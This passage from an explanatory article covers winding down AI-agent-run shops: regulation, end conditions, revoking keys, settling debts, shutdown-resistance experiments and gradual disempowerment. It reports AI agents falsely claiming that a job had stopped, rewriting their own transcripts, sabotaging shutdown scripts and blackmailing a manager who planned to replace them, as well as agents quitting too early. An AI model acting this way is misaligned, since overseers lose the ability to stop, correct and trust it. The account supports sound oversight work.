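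These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in late July postponed them to 2 December 2027, a date that the Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists employment among the postponed areas and notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

A system already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agent that began managing baristas in 2026 with no end date might therefore stay outside the rules for years. Switching such an agent to a new model could become expensive if that counts as a substantial modification, and Andon Labs has already changed Mona's model at least once.

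Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given staff some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as a dismissal. The law allows exceptions, but a person must usually still be available to review the decision.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A business with no end date continues until somebody closes it, and the argument for continuing is the same every month. Suppose a shop loses $2,000 a month and would cost $9,000 to close. Each month the owner can pay the $9,000, or lose another $2,000 and hope that sales improve. An owner who chose to wait in March faces the same choice in April and will wait again. After two years, the owner has lost $48,000 and would still have to pay $9,000 to close.

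The owner can avoid this by writing the end conditions before opening and having software outside the agent check them.

| Condition | How it is measured | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss limit | The bank balance falls to the cost of closing plus one month's loss | The shop closes |
| Failed reviews | The shop misses its written targets in two monthly reviews in a row | The shop closes unless the owner signs a new plan |
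| Absent owner | The owner has not pressed a confirmation button for 7, 14 or 30 days | Purchases stop, a second person takes over, then the shop closes |

The loss limit has to leave enough money to close properly. Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, so if finding a new tenant took six months, the rent would cost $45,000. With another $6,000 for final wages and refunds and $8,000 for losses between one monthly check and the next, the shop should close when it has $59,000 left. It had just over $60,000 after five months, and an ordinary owner in that position would already be preparing to close. If the landlord insisted on all of the remaining rent, the shop would never have had enough money to close.

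The review rule requires two failures in a row because a single failure can be bad luck. Suppose a sound business misses its targets in 10% of months by chance. A rule that closes it after one failure has a 72% chance of closing it within a year. Requiring two in a row lowers that chance to about 10%. A bad business that fails 70% of its reviews would still close after three or four months on average.

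The absent owner is the easiest case to overlook. Fermi, an agent whose operator vanished for two months, kept running on schedule. It did little damage because it had no money to spend, but a shop agent with a bank card would have kept buying. A second person who can step in for the owner needs legal authority as well as passwords. An ordinary power of attorney is not enough, because it ends when the owner dies.

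An owner can also decide to pause the agent first when any of these conditions occurs. A paused agent makes no purchases or promises, but people can still serve customers and pay staff. The pause needs its own deadline so that it doesn't become another way to put off the decision.

### Stopping the software

In a planned closure, the agent first uses a small reserved budget to list its open orders, promises, accounts and scheduled jobs. In an emergency, the owner skips this step and works from the ledger.

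To shut the agent down, the owner has to turn off its timers first, or the next heartbeat will start it again. The owner also has to disable the program that restarts the agent after a crash, because it would restart the agent after a deliberate stop too.

Next the owner revokes the API key with the model provider. This stops the lead agent and every sub-agent that uses the key, including any the owner has forgotten. But it does not stop ordinary programs the agent has written. A script that emails suppliers every morning doesn't use the model, so it will keep running.

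In the October 2026 study of agents as operating systems, Li and colleagues found that asking an agent to list its background jobs and stop them is not a reliable way to deal with such scripts. They compared agents with 116 functions that textbooks expect of an operating system, such as controlling programs and keeping a log that those programs can't alter. Only 11 carried over to agents intact, and 65 were missing. They then tested three coding agents, all running the same model, in sealed containers.

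- **Claude Code** reported that it had stopped a job and removed it from its list, but the job kept running.
- **Gemini CLI**, Google's agent, could list background jobs but had no tool for stopping them.
- **Codex CLI**, from OpenAI, stopped the job correctly.

The cause lies in how the agent starts a job. It often launches a small wrapper program, which launches the real one, and the agent lists the wrapper's process ID. Stopping that process can leave the real program running with no link to the agent. The owner sees an empty list and assumes everything has stopped.

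Each result was the same in all five runs, but five runs are too few to show that it always holds. Li and colleagues put the lower limit on the true rate of a result seen five times out of five at 57%. The results also come from particular versions, and the makers may have fixed the problems since. Either way, it is safer for the owner to copy the records, then shut down the whole machine and cancel any schedules that run on other companies' servers.

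Revoking access protects against anything the owner missed during the shutdown. In the study, sub-agents could write to the same places as their parent in all 45 runs, so a forgotten sub-agent may have the agent's full access. One program could also read the passwords and keys held by another program on the same account. A script may therefore still have a copy of a key that was deleted from the agent's settings, so the owner has to cancel the key with the bank, email provider or supplier that issued it. Changing a password may also leave existing logins open, and the owner has to end those separately.

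An owner shouldn't rely on the software to keep a complete list of these keys and logins. Bank statements and the mailbox help fill the gaps, since most services send a receipt or a welcome message.

After the business closes, a person should keep its mailbox and web address open and under their control, because customers, landlords and tax offices will keep writing. If the web address lapses, a stranger can register it, receive that mail and use it to reset passwords on any account the owner forgot.

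Finally, the owner checks that the agent has stopped. The outside alarm should go off within 45 minutes of the last heartbeat. The model bill, the card and the sent mail should then show no new activity for as long as the longest interval between scheduled jobs. A daily job that is still running will show up the next day, but a monthly one can take a month.

### Settling what the business owes

The business still owes its debts after the software stops. Staff should be paid first, partly because paying them late can add to the bill. In California, an employer must pay a dismissed employee's final wages immediately. An employer who wilfully fails to do so owes an extra day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days, or as much as $4,800 for someone who earns $160 a day. The employees at Andon Market have Andon Labs' guarantee, but an owner without a parent company will need the separate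 account for wages.

Customers need refunds for undelivered orders and unspent credit. The ledger lists the promises the agent recorded, and someone has to search the sent mail for the rest. A public notice with a closing date for claims will bring in some claims that the ledger and the mail search both miss.

The owner then has to deal with contracts that outlast the business, such as leases and Mona's electricity contract. They can look for a new tenant, negotiate an early end or pay for the remaining term. In California, a landlord generally can't claim rent that it could reasonably have recovered from a new tenant, so proposing one early reduces what the owner owes.

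The business's records have to remain available after the agent is shut down, because tax offices, former employees and injured customers can raise claims long after the shop has closed. Swedish companies such as the café's operator must keep their accounts for seven years. Copies should come from the bank, the till and the mail server as well as from the agent. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when run without permission checks, so a transcript alone is weak evidence of what an agent did.

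Keeping everything forever is not safe either, because the agent's notes may contain an employee's pay or a customer's address. The owner should delete these details once there is no longer a reason to hold them. In the study, deleting a note left a copy in the transcript, so the owner has to clear both.

### Do models resist being stopped?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on whether models resist being shut down. It gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, they saw a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. The models could see the shutdown script and had the access to change it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions didn't mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when they asked the model to allow it.

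Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and reached 97% in some set-ups. The models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system message, which is where an owner would naturally put it.

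Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed that this showed self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but had not been told which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told them that the shutdown took priority, o3 and the smaller o4-mini complied every time. Palisade replied that clearer wording helped but did not remove the behaviour in every model.

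A second dispute is about whether the tests are realistic. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that a manager planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options and knew of no such case in real use. When the model could reason about whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A low rate in a test may therefore understate the rate in real use.

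All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current one would interfere. For an owner, the motive matters less than the design of the switch. If a stop request that passes through the model fails 7% of the time, there is a 52% chance that at least one of ten requests will fail. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop because it had lost her earlier instruction, not because it was trying to preserve itself. The owner can stop the agent in all of these cases by revoking its key.

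The dispute does suggest how to word the instruction. An agent told only to "run the shop and make a profit" has a reason to treat closing as failure. The owner can add that stopping when a person orders it or an end condition is met takes priority over every other goal, and that an orderly closure counts as doing the job well.

Agents can also fail by stopping too soon. The Claude radio agent tried to stop broadcasting, and several of Bottleneck Labs' agents were inactive for most of their trial. An agent that gives up too easily leaves staff and customers without an answer, so the agent should not make the decision to close either.

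### From one shop to thousands

Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they started the company to address the risks of AI and to show what it can do. They expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and said "we'd rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". But Petersson has also described the company's vision as "to automate everything, every part of the organization". The company can sincerely hold both aims, though its Pion platform would help AI-run businesses spread.

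Businesses run by AI agents could multiply quickly, because software can copy an agent in minutes, while a human founder who wants a second shop has to find a second manager. Suppose an unattended online firm earns $1,000 a month after all its costs, and starting a copy takes $5,000. If every firm reinvests its profit, the number of firms doubles every five months, and one firm becomes 4,096 in five years. Real markets would run out of customers long before that, but the example shows that firms could spread quickly even if each earned only a small profit.

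Shutting down an agent also becomes harder once people depend on the business it runs. If a platform ran 1,000 shops, each with two employees, on one model, and somebody found a serious flaw in that model, pausing it would close every shop on the same day. The lost wages and sales would be certain and visible, while the harm from the flaw would still be a forecast. Staff, landlords, suppliers and owners would all have reasons to ask for another week, so the shutdown could be delayed even if no agent resisted it.

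Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a general version of this argument in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can bargain, strike or refuse. If AI does most of that work, this pressure weakens, even if nobody seizes power and each replacement makes sense. Changes in one system then speed up changes in another, for example when AI-run firms use their profits to influence the rules that govern them.

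Granting legal status to AI-run companies could add to the risks. Harari warned that it would give them access to the financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two scholars cited by AI Frontiers, see an advantage in letting advanced AI own property, because an agent with something to lose can be held to account. AI Frontiers adds that legal rights could also help an AI accumulate wealth and power, though a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them. Neither side has evidence yet, because no such agent has been fined.

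The most direct objection is that today's AI-run firms lose money, as most of the trials did. In the growth example, a firm that loses $1,000 a month never starts a second one, and it closes when its money runs out unless a person pays to keep it open. Cheaper models would help the online firms, but not every business. Andon Market's loss of about $8,000 a month appears to exclude the cost of running the model, so the shop would lose money even if the model were free.

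This is a good reason to think the present danger is small. It is a weaker guide to the next few years, because the best average score on the vending machine simulation roughly doubled during 2026, and the office vending business has already turned a profit with people's help. An online firm selling something that needs no shelves, rent or staff would probably be the first to profit without that help.

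Another objection is that corporations already outlive their founders, gather resources and employ people who would suffer if the business closed, and societies have learned to govern them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those corporations are full of people who can refuse an order or report a crime. Almost nobody on the staff of HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's start-up, could have done either, while two people at Andon Market could.

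Another objection is that the owners are still human, so any profits go to them, and the likely result is greater inequality among people rather than a loss of control to machines. Inequality may well be the more immediate problem. But people keep control only if owners understand the business and are willing to close it, and it is doubtful that an owner who reads only an AI manager's summaries meets either condition. If thousands of agents also run on a few developers' models, they will make the same mistakes at the same time, and their prices may also coincide, as they did in the simulated cartels.

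The argument is still a forecast, and nobody can yet put a probability on it, but its early signs would be easy to observe. Firms would pay their own model bills from sales, use the surplus to open more firms, and stay open after meeting the conditions their owners wrote for closing them.
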